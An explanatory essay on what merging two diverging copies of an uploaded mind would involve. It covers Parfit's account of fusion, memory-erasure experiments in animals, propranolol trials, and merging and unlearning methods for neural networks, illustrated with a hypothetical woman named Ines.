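# Selective deletion when copies of a mind are merged

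## What happens when copies of a mind are merged

If a human mind could run on a computer, somebody could copy it. The copies would begin with the same memories, beliefs, habits and attachments, but then their experiences would differ. Over time they would build up divergence, which is the memories, beliefs, desires and traits that one copy has and the other lacks. A merge would make the copies into one mind again. Philosophers call the joining of any two persons fusion, and they call the splitting of one person into two division or fission.

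"Original" means the mind as it was just before the copying. Both minds that exist afterwards are copies, even if one keeps running on the old machine, and neither has a better claim to be the real one. In *The Age of Em*, a forecast of a society of copied minds, Hanson (2016) similarly describes a new copy as having exactly the same memories and mental habits, but "new diverging experiences from that point forward".

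Merging copies of a mind could restore the original only if the copies discarded the effects of everything that had happened to them since they split. Together they hold more than the original did, and some of it may be incompatible or unwanted. Selective deletion means deliberately leaving out something that one copy had in order to preserve something else.

Merging copies of a mind is hypothetical. Writers on the subject usually have in mind whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces the inner causal workings of a particular brain as well as its outward behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) contrasts this with a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the language model would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would either find a trace of the memory or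 report that there was none. According to the report, the largest piece of human brain mapped down to the single synapse is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, and people have fully proofread only 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells in it.

Complete wiring diagrams exist for a few small animals, such as a roundworm and the fruit fly, but a wiring diagram is still far from a mind. After a new map of the male fly's nervous system started a trend of videos showing "virtual flies" playing computer games, Patrick Mineault pointed out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that "we have not uploaded flies". The map gives the number of connections between neurons but omits their exact strength and delay, and the electrical properties of each cell. Discussion of merging therefore relies on arguments from philosophical thought experiments and a small speculative literature on uploads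 (human minds moved onto computers).

### The case of Ines

In a hypothetical case, Ines is 40 and has lived about 14,600 days. She has a copy made, and the two resulting minds, A and B, live apart for 100 days. A spends that time nursing a dying friend. She learns a secret, promises to look after the friend's sister, and is left grieving and patient. B spends it running a firm. She cheats a business partner and becomes bold and distrustful. A and B are then due to merge.

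### Parfit's account of fusion

The word "remember" seems to imply that people can remember only their own experiences, and it isn't obvious whose experiences A's and B's are once only one mind is left. In *Personal Identity*, Derek Parfit (1971) avoids this problem by using a wider concept from the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, called quasi-memory or q-memory. Someone q-remembers an experience if she has a belief about a past experience that seems in itself like a memory, somebody did have that experience, and her belief depends on the experience in the same way as an ordinary memory does.

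A q-memory must depend on the original experience in the right way. If engineers wrote the friend's last evening into B's mind from A's diary, B might end up with a vivid and accurate belief about that evening, but not a q-memory of it. An ordinary memory is a q-memory of one's own experience, so the wider term still covers ordinary memories while leaving open whose experience is remembered.

Parfit first applies the idea to a mind that divides for only a few minutes. He imagines that he can disconnect the two halves of his brain at will. Near the end of a maths exam, he sees two ways of tackling the last problem, so he divides his mind, works on one calculation with each half, and reunites to write out the better result. While he is divided, neither stream of thought is aware of the other. When he reunites, he suddenly seems to remember having just done both calculations, each without being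 aware of the other. This is strange, but it is coherent and easy enough to imagine. It is also a very mild case, because the halves share one body and are divided too briefly to come to want different things.

In fusion proper, as Parfit describes it, two separate people come together, their bodies grow into one while they are unconscious, and one person wakes up. This person can q-remember living both lives and need not lose any of these q-memories. In the case of Ines, A was at a bedside on day 50 and B was in an office. Both of those things happened, so the two memories don't contradict each other, even though they cover the same afternoon. The merged Ines would, however, have to give up the assumption that everything she remembers from the inside lies along a single path through the world.

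Parfit expected that people who knew they could q-remember other people's lives would have memories in a more guarded form ("Someone—probably I—did that") and would sometimes have to work out who it was. If each memory and trait had a provenance label showing which copy it came from, the merged Ines would not have to work this out. *Merging*, an entry in the shared science-fiction encyclopedia Orion's Arm, describes software that tags every memory and trait in this way, so that the merged person can tell which of the two earlier minds it came from.

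"But some things must be lost," Parfit continues. Two people who fuse will have different characteristics, desires and intentions, and these raise a difficulty that memories do not. Some are compatible. Suppose Parfit likes the architect Palladio and intends to visit Venice, and is about to fuse with someone who likes the painter Giotto and intends to visit Padua. He can know that the resulting person will have both tastes and both intentions. Others are incompatible. If Parfit hates red hair and always votes Labour, and the other person loves red hair and always votes Conservative, he says the resulting person will be indifferent to red hair and a floating voter.

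Behind these verdicts lies a rule, which Parfit offers only as a suggestion. Incompatible dispositions of equal strength cancel out. Where the strengths differ, the stronger one survives in a weakened form. It works like adding numbers with opposite signs: a liking of 5 and a dislike of 5 make 0, and a liking of 5 with a dislike of 2 leaves a liking of 3. (The numbers are only an illustration. Parfit gives none, and he doesn't explain how anyone would measure the strength of a taste.)

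How much *must* be deleted depends on how the disposition is described. Nobody can always vote Labour and always vote Conservative, and *Parfit on Personal Identity*, a set of teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, adds that nobody can both intend to go shopping and intend not to go. In these cases, logic requires that something be lost. But a person can be attracted to red hair and repelled by it at once, which is not the same as being indifferent to it, so a merged mind might well keep both attitudes and be uncomfortable. Whether two intentions are compatible can also depend on circumstances. The intentions to see Venice and Padua are compatible if there is time for both cities, but not if only one free day is left before the flight home.

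Parfit extends the idea of q-memory to other relations between a person and her past. One person can q-intend an action that another will perform. Before the copying, for example, Ines could have q-intended that one copy would carry on her career and the other would try something new. Parfit also allows for q-ambitions, q-promises and q-responsibility. After the merge, A's promise to look after the sister is at least a q-promise of the merged Ines, and she may be q-responsible for B's fraud.

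From these pieces he builds two relations that any account of merging needs. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links between a mind at two times: a q-memory and the experience remembered, a q-intention and the act that carries it out, or a trait present at both times. It comes in degrees, since there can be more or fewer links, and it isn't transitive. Psychological continuity needs only an overlapping chain of direct links, and it is transitive. At 90 the merged Ines might remember much of her seventies, at 75 much of her fifties, and so on back to the bedside, even though at 90 she kept no memory, intention or trait of A's. She would then be continuous with A but no longer connected to her.

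Continuity in Parfit's sense requires a chain of psychological connections that runs in one direction in time, so A and B are each continuous with the original but not with each other, however alike they are. Only the merge produces a later mind that is continuous with both. This does not settle whether A and B survive the merge or undergo something more like death, and Parfit thought fusion was not clearly either.

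### Merging as an engineering proposal

Parfit could leave the mechanism of merging unspecified. Sotala and Valpola (2012) try to describe part of it in *Coalescing Minds*, though they admit to passing over most of the details. They start from the corpus callosum, the bundle of 200 to 250 million nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. On their reading of the research, cutting it produces two conscious minds in one skull. They infer that a rich enough set of artificial connections between two brains, probably millions at least, should turn two minds into one.

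Sotala and Valpola consider three ways of joining two minds. Engineers could wire two biological brains together directly. They could give each person an exocortex, a prosthetic extension that gradually comes into use alongside the brain, and then link the extensions. Or they could upload both people first, after which a connection between a neuron of Albert's and a neuron of Bob's might be no different in kind from a connection between two of Albert's own. Direct wiring seems easiest to Sotala and Valpola, but they prefer the exocortex because they think that a biological brain can support only one focus of conscious attention and that a joined mind with several would need some component in between. They also expect the exocortex to arrive before full uploading. One of the reasons they give for merging is close to the case of Ines. A mind might copy itself and join with the copy to think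 about several things at once. They allow for joined minds that keep several streams of conscious thought, which is looser than the merge of A and B into a single mind.

They briefly propose merging memories by combining the changes in connection strength that each stream of thought has produced, since the brain stores what it learns as such changes, spread across the network. This would be very difficult. The blog post *Mind uploading and continuity* (2025) argues that each change is relative to the state of the network in which it occurred, so once two copies have had different experiences, the same change may no longer amount to the same memory in both. The post suggests recording the sensory signals that reach one copy and playing them back to the other. This would give the second copy something like the experience itself, but it would require an enormous amount of data.

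Hanson is more sceptical. He assumes in his forecast that emulated minds could not be usefully reorganized beyond a limited set of tweaks, because people will still understand complex brains poorly even after they can copy them. If he is right, copying could arrive long before merging, but nobody has the evidence to tell whether he is.

*Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) argues that the human self is not like a text or a computer program, and that bits of selves cannot be patched together to make another self, because the concept of a self is too closely tied to ideas of unity and integrity. This seems a fair description of how people now use the word. It is weaker as a prediction about what would happen to A and B, since somebody would wake up after the merge whether or not she fit our concept of a self.

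Sotala and Valpola list six barriers to merging. Merging might injure the minds, since brains did not evolve to be joined and nobody knows what kind of merge would produce a sane person. The minds might have conflicting preferences, or discover the conflict too late, like two communists who merge and then find that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. They might care too much about their separate identities to merge. They might be keeping secrets, including other people's. They might distrust each other, and with reason, because an enemy could build a flawed mind and send it to merge with them. The last barrier is a group of legal and ethical questions, such as when a mind may consent to merging and whether contracts one mind signed before merging bind the merged mind.

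### What a shared past changes

Several of the barriers to merging are lower for A and B than for Albert and Bob or Parfit's two voters, because those pairs are strangers. At the merge, A and B have each lived 14,700 days, and 14,600 of these, just over 99%, are shared. They have the same childhood, and 100 days ago they had the same tastes and politics. Both know any secret Ines kept at 39, and any contract she signed at that age is part of both their pasts. The technical problem should be smaller too, because their two networks started out with identical connections.

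Counting the days makes this merge look easier than it is, because all the difficulty comes from the last 100 days of each copy. B doesn't know A's secret, and whoever confided it may not have wanted B to know. B has learned to distrust people, possibly including A. The merge can also change how shared memories feel. If Ines knew the friend before the copying, B remembers her as someone who was alive when they last met. After the merge, these become memories of someone who has died, so they feel different even though the facts in them are the same.

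### Three reasons for leaving something out

Something from A or B might be left out of the merged mind because it contradicts something else, because there is no room for it, or because it is unwanted. These reasons are easy to confuse, but they don't justify the same things.

Parfit had contradiction in mind, but it probably applies to less of Ines than a list of adjectives would suggest. A became patient and B became bold, but plenty of people are patient with the sick and bold in business. The real clash is between B's distrust and whatever trust in people A still has from before. Even there, the merged Ines might live with the tension, since Sotala and Valpola remark that individual humans have plenty of contradictory preferences and often find it difficult to choose between them.

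Lack of room can mean lack of storage, but this hardly matters for a single merge. If the merged Ines kept everything, she would have 14,800 days of memories, less than 1% more than either copy had before. Storage could matter for someone who merged regularly. A person who always had ten copies running and merged them every 100 days would gain 1,000 days of memories each time, and would double a forty-year stock in about four years. Lack of time is the more pressing problem. The merged Ines has one life in which to run a firm and look after the sister. The two intentions don't contradict each other, but if both are full-time work she can't carry out both, just as someone with a single free day can't spend it in both Venice and Padua.

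Other things could be kept, but somebody would rather not have them. A's grief might be one example, and B's memory of defrauding her partner almost certainly is. The memory of the fraud contradicts nothing that A remembers, and it takes up very little space.

A rough test is whether something would have to be deleted even if everyone concerned wanted to keep it. If so, the merge itself justifies losing something, and the remaining question is which of the competing things should go. If not, the deletion rests only on a preference, and it matters whose preference it is. A and B may disagree, and the merged Ines, who will have to live with the result, doesn't exist yet. Other people may have a stake too. The partner whom B cheated might reasonably object to deleting the memory of the fraud to preserve Ines's good opinion of herself. Unwantedness is therefore the hardest of the three reasons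 to defend, which gives people a motive to present it as one of the others. They might claim, for instance, that a person as gentle as A could not possibly accommodate what B did.

It may not be possible to remove only the memory. B's boldness and distrust developed in the same weeks as the fraud, and Sotala and Valpola leave open whether memories can pass from one mind to another without the values, preferences and goals that go with them.

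## Whether one part of a mind can be removed without harming the rest

Suppose A and B agree that the merged Ines should keep A's patience but lose A's grief and B's memory of the fraud. An engineer could do this only if the patience, the grief and the memory are separate enough to remove one at a time. Whether they are depends on how a mind stores what it has learned.

### Written records and shared connections

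Deletion is easiest in a store of separate written records, which some software agents built on language models have. Menon (2026), in *Persistent Identity in AI Agents*, describes soul.py, an open-source program that keeps an agent's personality and values in one text file and a log of its conversations in another. Anyone with access can delete a line from the log without changing the others.

Even these files are not fully independent, because what is in the log affects how the agent interprets its values. An instruction to be generous to old clients does little once the log no longer shows who they are. Menon expresses the cost of losing a component as an inequality:

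remaining identity ≥ 1 − w − (δ₁ + δ₂ + …)

Here w is the lost component's share of the whole, and each δ is the damage to another component that depended on it. If an agent has five components with a share of 0.2 each, and losing one costs each of the other four 0.05, at least 1 − 0.2 − (4 × 0.05) = 0.6 remains. Menon only sketches a proof and treats the real degree of independence as an open empirical question. The inequality is still useful because it separates the intended loss (w) from the side effects (the δs). These side effects can be close to zero for text files, but they are most of the problem for a brain.

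In a brain, many memories can share the same synapses, the connections between neurons whose strengths change with learning. Neuroscientists call this distributed storage, and a toy network with three connections, each of strength 1, shows why it makes deletion difficult. Each memory uses two connections, and its strength is the sum of theirs. The memory of the bedside uses connections 1 and 2, the memory of the fraud uses 2 and 3, and the memory of a childhood holiday uses 1 and 3, so each has a strength of 2.

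If an engineer deletes the fraud by setting both of its connections to 0, the bedside and the holiday each drop to 1. A more careful engineer, who knows about the bedside but not the holiday, might change only connection 3, from 1 to −1. The bedside then stays at 2, but the fraud and the holiday both fall to 0. Strengths of 2, 0 and 0 would remove the fraud and leave the other two memories at 2. To find this solution, the engineer has to know about every memory that should survive, and has to change connection 1, which the fraud doesn't use. If there are more memories than connections, there will usually be no way to remove one memory and leave all the others unchanged.

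Real brains have vastly more connections than this, and two memories may overlap very little, so we can't work out by arithmetic how bad the side effects would be. The early evidence was discouraging. In the first half of the twentieth century, Karl Lashley taught rats to run mazes and cut out pieces of their cortex, the brain's outer layer. According to *Mapping memory at scale*, a 2026 review, removing even extensive areas did not selectively erase a specific memory. However, cutting out tissue is a very imprecise way to target a single memory.

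### Erasing one memory in an animal

In *Selective erasure of a fear memory*, Han and colleagues (2009) tested whether killing a small group of neurons could remove a fear memory in mice. They first used a virus to raise the level of a protein called CREB in a small portion of the neurons in the lateral amygdala, a region important for fear. Neurons with more CREB are more likely to help store a new fear. The team then taught the mice to fear a tone by pairing it with a mild electric shock. Frightened mice freeze, so the team measured the memory by how long the mice froze when they heard the tone again. After the team killed the high-CREB neurons with a toxin, the mice froze much less, and the memory had not come back 12 days later. Killing a similar number of random neurons in the same region did not have this effect. The mice that lost their high-CREB neurons could learn the fear again,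 so the region still worked.

This is good evidence that one memory can be removed without destroying the ability to form others. However, before the mice acquired the memory, the team had influenced which cells would hold it. Nobody will have done that for A's grief unless the engineers plan for deletion when they make the copies. *The first two decades of CREB-memory research* describes how Yu Zhou's team silenced such neurons instead of killing them. The mice remembered less while the neurons were silenced, but their memory returned to normal afterwards. Silencing might appeal to Ines if she is cautious, because she could undo it, but the memory would still be there.

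Killing a neuron also damages anything else it helps to store, which can include other experiences from around the same time. According to *How Fear Memory is Updated*, a 2025 review, the same cells tend to link two frightening events that a rodent experiences within six hours of each other, but not events more than a day apart. If people are similar, what A learned about patience on a bad evening may well share cells with the grief she felt then.

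Individual synapses seem to be a better target. In *Labelling and optical erasure of synaptic memory traces in the motor cortex*, Hayashi-Takagi, Yagishita and colleagues (2015) trained mice to balance on a rotating rod. Their molecular probe marks recently grown spines, the tiny bumps on neurons where most excitatory synapses sit, and shrinks them under blue light. In one layer of the motor cortex, training remodelled about 15% of the spines in about 16% of the neurons (Hoshiba, Wada and Hayashi-Takagi, 2017, *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning*). When the team switched on the light, the mice lost the skill, and the mice that had improved the most lost the most. Shrinking spines that had grown during a different movement task did not affect the skill.

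Hoshiba and colleagues add that two such tasks overlapped more in the neurons they used than in the synapses. More than half of the spines that the second task strengthened had not been strengthened by the first, though some were shared. Medical Xpress (2018) reports a similar result for fear. Mice learned to fear one tone and, five hours later, another. The two memories shared neurons, but complete amnesia for one left the other intact. The Scientist's *Memories Erased from Snail Neurons* reports that researchers separately reversed different kinds of memory at connections to a single nerve cell in sea slugs.

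So sharing neurons does not rule out selective deletion. The timing is more worrying for A, whose oldest bedside memories will be 100 days old at the merge. *The Role of Rac GTPase in Dendritic Spine Morphogenesis and Memory* reports that the blue light disrupted the balancing skill immediately after training and one day later, but not two days later. *Neuronal Activity at Synapse Resolution* notes that the damage is also permanent, because nobody can restore a spine that the light has disrupted.

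Coda, Watt and colleagues (2025), in *Cell-type- and locus-specific epigenetic editing of memory expression*, weakened slightly older memories in mice. They left the cells alive and turned down one gene, Arc, which helps neurons adjust their synapses, only in cells that had been active while the mice learned to fear a place. Two days after the training, nine mice with this edit froze less than nine controls. The edit also weakened the fear when the team switched it on four days after training, after the memory had settled. The mice still had some of the fear. The team also reversed an edit within the same animal, but that edit had strengthened a memory, so the experiment doesn't show that a weakened memory can be restored.

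Coda and colleagues checked for side effects by measuring how far the mice moved and how anxious they were, and found no difference. These checks are sensible for a mouse, but they would miss most of what Ines might worry about. A mouse that had lost some unrelated memory along with the fear could easily have passed them.

### Telling a deleted memory from a hidden one

An animal that stops showing a memory may still have it. The Scientist reports that Susumu Tonegawa's group gave mice a drug that made them forget their fear of a cage. The fear returned when the group reactivated the neurons that had been active while the mice learned it. Tonegawa concluded that in this kind of amnesia the memory may survive but be inaccessible.

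In the preprint *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) tested whether mice had lost a memory by measuring how fast they relearned it. If a mouse relearns something much faster than it first learned it, some of the memory probably remained. The mice first learned that each of two tones brought sugar water half of the time. One group then heard the first tone without sugar until they stopped licking to it. When the sugar came back, these mice relearned within a few trials. A second group also heard the first tone without sugar, but the second tone, played in between, still brought sugar. These mice relearned the first tone as slowly as they had originally learned it, and 40% of them never did.

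The team's explanation is that mice store a backward link, the share of rewards that the tone preceded, and work out the forward prediction from it:

P(sugar after tone) = P(tone before sugar) × P(sugar) / P(tone)

Suppose there is only one tone, which sounds in 10% of moments, and sugar comes in 5%, always after the tone. The backward link is 1, so the mouse expects sugar after half of the tones (1 × 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.5). If the sugar stops, the prediction drops to 0 but the backward link stays at 1, so the prediction can recover as soon as the sugar returns. Sugar that arrives without the tone weakens the backward link, which makes the selectivity fragile. When the team gave another group of mice sugar with no tone before it, they became slow to relearn both tones, because the sugar had weakened both backward links.

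The opposite mistake is also possible, because a network can look badly damaged while its memories are intact. *Artificial hibernation reveals synaptic engram architecture associated with memory retention*, a 2026 paper from Kazumasa Tanaka's team, reports that mice kept their memory through artificial hibernation even though neurons in the hippocampus, a region needed for forming memories of events, lost many spines and synapses. Some of the surviving spines connect to nerve endings that each serve several synapses, and Tanaka told GEN, a biotechnology magazine, that "not every synapse matters". An engineer who removed most of the synapses involved in the fraud might therefore remove almost none of the memory.

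Adding new memories can also harm existing ones. In *Contamination of Engram Coactivity Networks During Forgetting*, also a preprint, An, Yang and Wang (2026) let mice explore somewhere new after they had learned where an object was. The mice forgot the location if they explored soon after learning, but not if the memory had already settled. Writing B's 100 days into A's network is not much like a mouse exploring a new place, but it might disturb A's newest memories even if nobody wanted to delete anything.

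### Taking the feeling out of a memory

Ines might want to remember her friend's death and grieve less. Some psychiatrists have tried something similar with propranolol, a drug that blocks some of the effects of adrenaline and noradrenaline. The idea relies on reconsolidation, in which a recalled memory seems to become briefly changeable and the brain has to store it again. If the drug interferes with storing the emotional part, the person might still remember the facts.

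The clearest separation of a learned fact from part of the reaction to it comes from a laboratory experiment. In *Beyond extinction* (2009), Kindt, Soeter and Vervliet taught healthy volunteers that a certain picture came before a shock. When tested later, volunteers who had taken propranolol before a reminder no longer startled more at that picture than at others, but they still expected the shock. Other groups have had trouble reproducing this, including Chalkia and colleagues, whose 2019 paper is titled *Acute but not permanent effects of propranolol on fear memory expression in humans*.

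The clinical results are mixed as well. Brunet and colleagues (2018), in *Reduction of PTSD Symptoms With Pre-Reactivation Propranolol Therapy*, treated 60 adults with long-standing post-traumatic stress disorder. Once a week for six weeks, the patients took either propranolol or a placebo and briefly recalled the trauma 90 minutes later. Afterwards the propranolol group scored 11.5 points better on a clinician-rated symptom scale. The placebo group also improved a great deal, so recalling the trauma in a supportive setting may account for much of the benefit. Roullet and colleagues (2021) ran a similar trial with 66 patients and found no overall advantage for the drug at the end of treatment.

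Even a reliable version of this treatment might not suit A. A startle can be mistaken, as when somebody jumps at a harmless picture. Grief partly consists of knowing that someone is dead and caring about her, so it isn't obvious how an engineer could remove the grief without changing the knowledge or the caring.

### Traits that outlast the memories behind them

People with amnesia provide better evidence that a trait can survive without the memories behind it. The patient H.M., who could hardly form new memories after brain surgery, got better from day to day at tracing a star in a mirror, though he didn't remember practising. Menon retells the neurologist Oliver Sacks's account of Jimmie G., whose experience reset to 1945 every few minutes. Jimmie still responded to music, took part meaningfully in religious services and carried out complex tasks he had learned.

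Jimmie's character was largely in place before his memory failed, however, and A's patience is new. A closer case is W.J., a student whom Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom described in *Self-Knowledge of an Amnesic Patient* (1996). After a head injury, she temporarily couldn't remember anything that had happened to her at college. She could still describe what she was like there, and her answers agreed well with those she gave after her memory returned. She knew how she had changed without remembering the events of that time. But her memories came back, so they must have been in her brain all along, and might have been supporting what she knew.

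Endel Tulving's *Self-Knowledge of an Amnesic Individual Is Represented Abstractly* (1993) describes a patient, K.C., who could not recall a single event from his life and whose personality had changed after the accident that injured him. Yet he described his new personality much as his mother did. This shows that he could learn what he was like without remembering particular events. The personality change itself, however, may have been caused by the injury rather than by anything he learned.

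These cases make it plausible that the merged Ines could stay patient after losing the memory of the bedside, but her grief might stay too. Feinstein, Duff and Tranel (2010), in *Sustained Experience of Emotion after Loss of Memory in Patients with Amnesia*, showed sad film clips to patients with damage to the hippocampus. The patients soon forgot much of what they had seen but went on feeling sad. Deleting the memory of the bedside could likewise leave Ines grieving without knowing for whom. Keeping A's patience without her grief would require removing one lasting disposition while keeping another that had grown out of the same events, and this did not happen in any of these patients.

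### Merging and unlearning in artificial networks

People already carry out both operations on artificial neural networks. Engineers take several copies of a network, train each on a different task, and merge them into one. Like A and B, the copies start out identical, and each one learns through changes to shared connection strengths, called weights.

Simply averaging the changes lets opposite ones cancel out and dilutes those that only one copy needed. *TIES-Merging* (2023), by Yadav, Tam and colleagues, describes a method that tries to avoid this. It first trims each copy's changes, setting the smallest to zero. Then, for each weight, it adds up the remaining changes and elects the sign, positive or negative, of the total. Finally it averages only the changes that have the elected sign, and adds the result, usually scaled, to the original weights. In this invented example with five weights,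 each copy keeps its three largest changes:

| Weight | A's change | B's change | A trimmed | B trimmed | TIES result | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.9 | +0.5 | +0.9 | +0.5 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| 2 | +0.6 | −0.8 | +0.6 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| 3 | −0.1 | +0.7 | 0 | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| 4 | +0.4 | −0.1 | +0.4 | 0 | +0.4 | +0.15 |
| 5 | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.05 |

The copies changed weight 2 in opposite directions. B's change is slightly larger, so it survives at full strength and A's is deleted. Under Parfit's suggested rule for dispositions, the stronger side would have survived in a weakened form. The copies changed weight 5 in the same direction, but the change is too small to keep. Yadav and colleagues found that networks trained on one task did almost as well with only the largest 20% of their changes, so trimming is often harmless to the abilities that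 somebody tested. But the method cannot distinguish a grudge from a skill, and anything that depended on many tiny changes could vanish without anyone choosing to delete it.

More recent results are a reason for caution even about the tested abilities. *A Systematic Study of Model Merging Techniques in Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) compared six merging methods on four language models. Only the simplest method, which adds up the scaled changes without trying to resolve conflicts between them, reliably improved performance. The more elaborate methods usually made the merged models noticeably worse.

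Unlearning is the attempt to remove particular knowledge from a trained network without retraining it from scratch. The main difficulty is that the knowledge tends to come back. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, made models unlearn a set of facts and then retrained them on some of these facts. The models recovered 88% of their pre-unlearning accuracy on the other facts, so most of the information must still have been in the weights.

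*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, reports that unlearning methods that try to protect a model's other abilities left the model with about 21% of the knowledge it was supposed to forget. When the researchers rounded the model's weights to four bits each, the figure rose to 83%. Protecting the other abilities had kept the changes to the weights so small that rounding undid many of them. This is an uncomfortable trade-off for Ines, because the more gently an engineer deletes the fraud, the more likely it is to remain.

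### What would be different in an uploaded brain

Unlike a researcher working on a mouse, an engineer working on an uploaded brain could read every connection, set it to any value, and restore a state saved before the deletion if something went wrong. By comparing A with a saved state of the original Ines, she could also list every connection that had changed in A during the 100 days. The list would include the changes behind the grief, the patience, the secret and everything else A learned in that time, but it wouldn't show which changes belonged to which, and resetting them all would just restore the original Ines.

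Artificial networks offer the same freedom, and deletion is still unreliable there. But they learn differently from brains, and the information they store may be more or less tangled. The animal experiments involve real brains, but the memories are of a tone and a shock, or of balancing on a rod, and most were a few days old. A's grief presumably involves much of what she remembers about her friend, including memories from before the copying. Moving parts between copies is harder still, because, according to Sotala and Valpola, an area of the cortex has to learn what the signals from its neighbours mean. A piece of A's network might therefore not work as patience until the areas around it had learned to use it.

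They also mention a test suggested by Carl Shulman. If some uploads are willing to be experimented on, engineers could make spare copies, try a change on each, and delete the failures. Ethics aside, this would test deletion on the kind of mind in question. But somebody would still need to know what to look for. A spare copy of Ines might seem well for a month, and nobody would notice that she had stopped caring about the friend's sister until the sister needed something.

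## Rules for choosing between contents that cannot both be kept

Even if engineers could keep or remove any single belief or attitude without side effects, somebody would still have to decide what the merged Ines gets where A and B disagree.

The friend's sister is a simple case. A has spent weeks with her and likes her a lot. B met her once, when she came to the firm to ask for a loan, and found her slightly annoying. Let A's liking be +8 and B's dislike −3 (again, the numbers are invented). There are four basic treatments:

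| Treatment | The merged Ines's attitude to the sister |
|---|---|
| Keep one side | +8 if she keeps A's, −3 if she keeps B's |
| Blend the two | +5 |
| Drop both | None, or whatever the original felt |
| Keep both and mark the conflict | +8 with the label "from A" and −3 with the label "from B" |

The +5 comes from Parfit's suggestion that the stronger of two opposed attitudes survives in a weakened form. Deleting B's dislike would also leave Ines liking the sister, but at +8. Suppose the sister falls ill, and Ines would take in only someone she likes at +6 or more. Ines would take her in if B's dislike had been deleted, but not if it had been blended with A's liking, so deletion and compromise produce different people. The blended Ines would also have trouble working out why she is cooler towards the sister than A was, because B's annoyance no longer exists as a separate feeling that she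 could examine and reject.

Blending only works for things that come in degrees. If A remembers that the funeral was on a Tuesday and B heard that it was on a Thursday, Ines shouldn't conclude that it was on a Wednesday. She could blend how confident she is in each day, or drop both and not know the day. Dropping both treats the copies equally, but here it throws away good evidence, since A was at the funeral and B wasn't.

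### Comparing both copies with the original

The sensible treatment depends partly on what Ines was like before the copying. Programmers merging two edited versions of a file usually compare both with the original, in what they call a three-way merge. If a line changed in only one version, the merge takes that change, but if it changed differently in each, somebody has to review the conflicting edits.

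With a saved state of the original, engineers could do the same for Ines, and it would sometimes give a surprising answer. Suppose they add each copy's change to the original's attitude:

| Original | A's change | B's change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +8 | −3 | +5 |
| +8 | 0 | −11 | −3 |
| −3 | +11 | 0 | +8 |

A ends at +8 and B at −3 in every row, but the merged Ines is different each time. Parfit's rule uses only the two attitudes at the time of the merge, so it gives +5 in every row. The problem with adding changes is that the result can be stronger than anything either copy ever felt. If the original felt nothing and both copies came to like the sister at +8, the sum is +16.

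Many of the differences between A and B are changes that only one copy underwent, and these don't conflict. The original had no grief for the friend and no memory of a fraud. Only A acquired the grief and only B acquired the memory, so a three-way merge, which compares both copies with the original, would include both. Ines might not want either one, but the merge would add them without anyone deciding whether to keep them.

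The comparison may also give too little weight to what stayed the same. If B became distrustful and A didn't, the merge takes B's distrust, because A's trust counts as no change. But A may have had several good reasons to stop trusting people during those 100 days and found each time that her trust was justified. Her trust would then have been tested, but the comparison would treat it the same as trust she had never questioned.

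Two one-sided changes can also be impossible to combine, such as A's promise to the sister and a full-time contract B signed at the firm. The comparison wouldn't show a clash, because neither copy changed anything the other had changed.

Alex Warth describes a similar problem in Livelymerge, a system in which several people can work on the same running program at once. For example, a program might store the list 1, 2, 3, 4 by recording only which item follows each one. One user swaps 2 and 3, which gives 1, 3, 2, 4. Another starts from the same original list and swaps 3 and 4, which gives 1, 2, 4, 3. Both lists are valid, and the changes conflict only over what follows item 3, but neither way of resolving that conflict gives a valid list. The first user put 2 after 3, and the second made 3 the end of the list. If the merge keeps the second user's change, the list becomes 1, 3, and items 2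 and 4 drop out. If it keeps the first user's change, the list becomes 1, 3, 2, 4, 3, 2, 4 and repeats forever.

Warth attributes the problem to merging software that repeats the effects of each change without accounting for what the user was trying to do. He would prefer to record the intended operations, replay them all in one order, and skip any that would break a rule of the data structure. The drawback is that an operation that arrives late but belongs earlier in the order can undo work the system had already accepted. He also mentions a stricter database, Coln, which blocks any merge that would break a declared rule until somebody has repaired the data.

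Refusing the merge is an option for Ines too. A and B could stay separate until B has negotiated her way out of the contract or A has found someone else to help the sister. If nothing forces them to merge on a particular day, this seems better than letting a rule choose which commitment to break. Warth adds that his team has had less trouble with such failures than they expected because of some careful programming, which he regards as a stopgap.

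### Giving up as few beliefs as possible

Some contradictions only appear when three or more beliefs come together. Suppose B's business partner is an old colleague whom Ines knew before the copying. Between them, A and B have these beliefs about him:

- p: he hid invoices from the firm. B believes this because she found some missing.
- If p then q: if he hid invoices, he is dishonest. Both copies inherited this from the original.
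- Not q: he isn't dishonest. A still believes this from before the copying.

Any two of these are compatible, but all three together are not. A three-way merge would settle the matter in B's favour, because B changed her mind about the partner and A didn't. Logicians have developed a method that doesn't depend on who changed what.

*On the logic of theory change* (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1985) studies contraction, the removal of a proposition from a body of beliefs. The remaining beliefs should no longer imply the proposition, and no belief should be removed unnecessarily. A person with inconsistent beliefs can apply contraction to the contradiction, removing only enough beliefs that the rest no longer imply it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* calls this consolidation.

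To do this, Ines looks for the largest consistent subsets of her beliefs. A subset is "largest" in this sense if putting back anything she left out would bring the contradiction back. Here there are three:

| She keeps | She gives up | What she then thinks of the partner |
|---|---|---|
| p; if p then q | not q | He hid invoices, so he is dishonest |
| p; not q | if p then q | He hid invoices but is honest all the same |
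| if p then q; not q | p | He is honest, so he didn't hide invoices |

She could pick one of these subsets. If she thinks several are equally good, under the 1985 method she keeps only what they share. For example, if she is torn between the two subsets that contain p, she keeps p and suspends judgment on whether he is dishonest. If she is torn between all three, she gives up all three beliefs, because each is missing from one of the subsets, even though giving up any one would have been enough.

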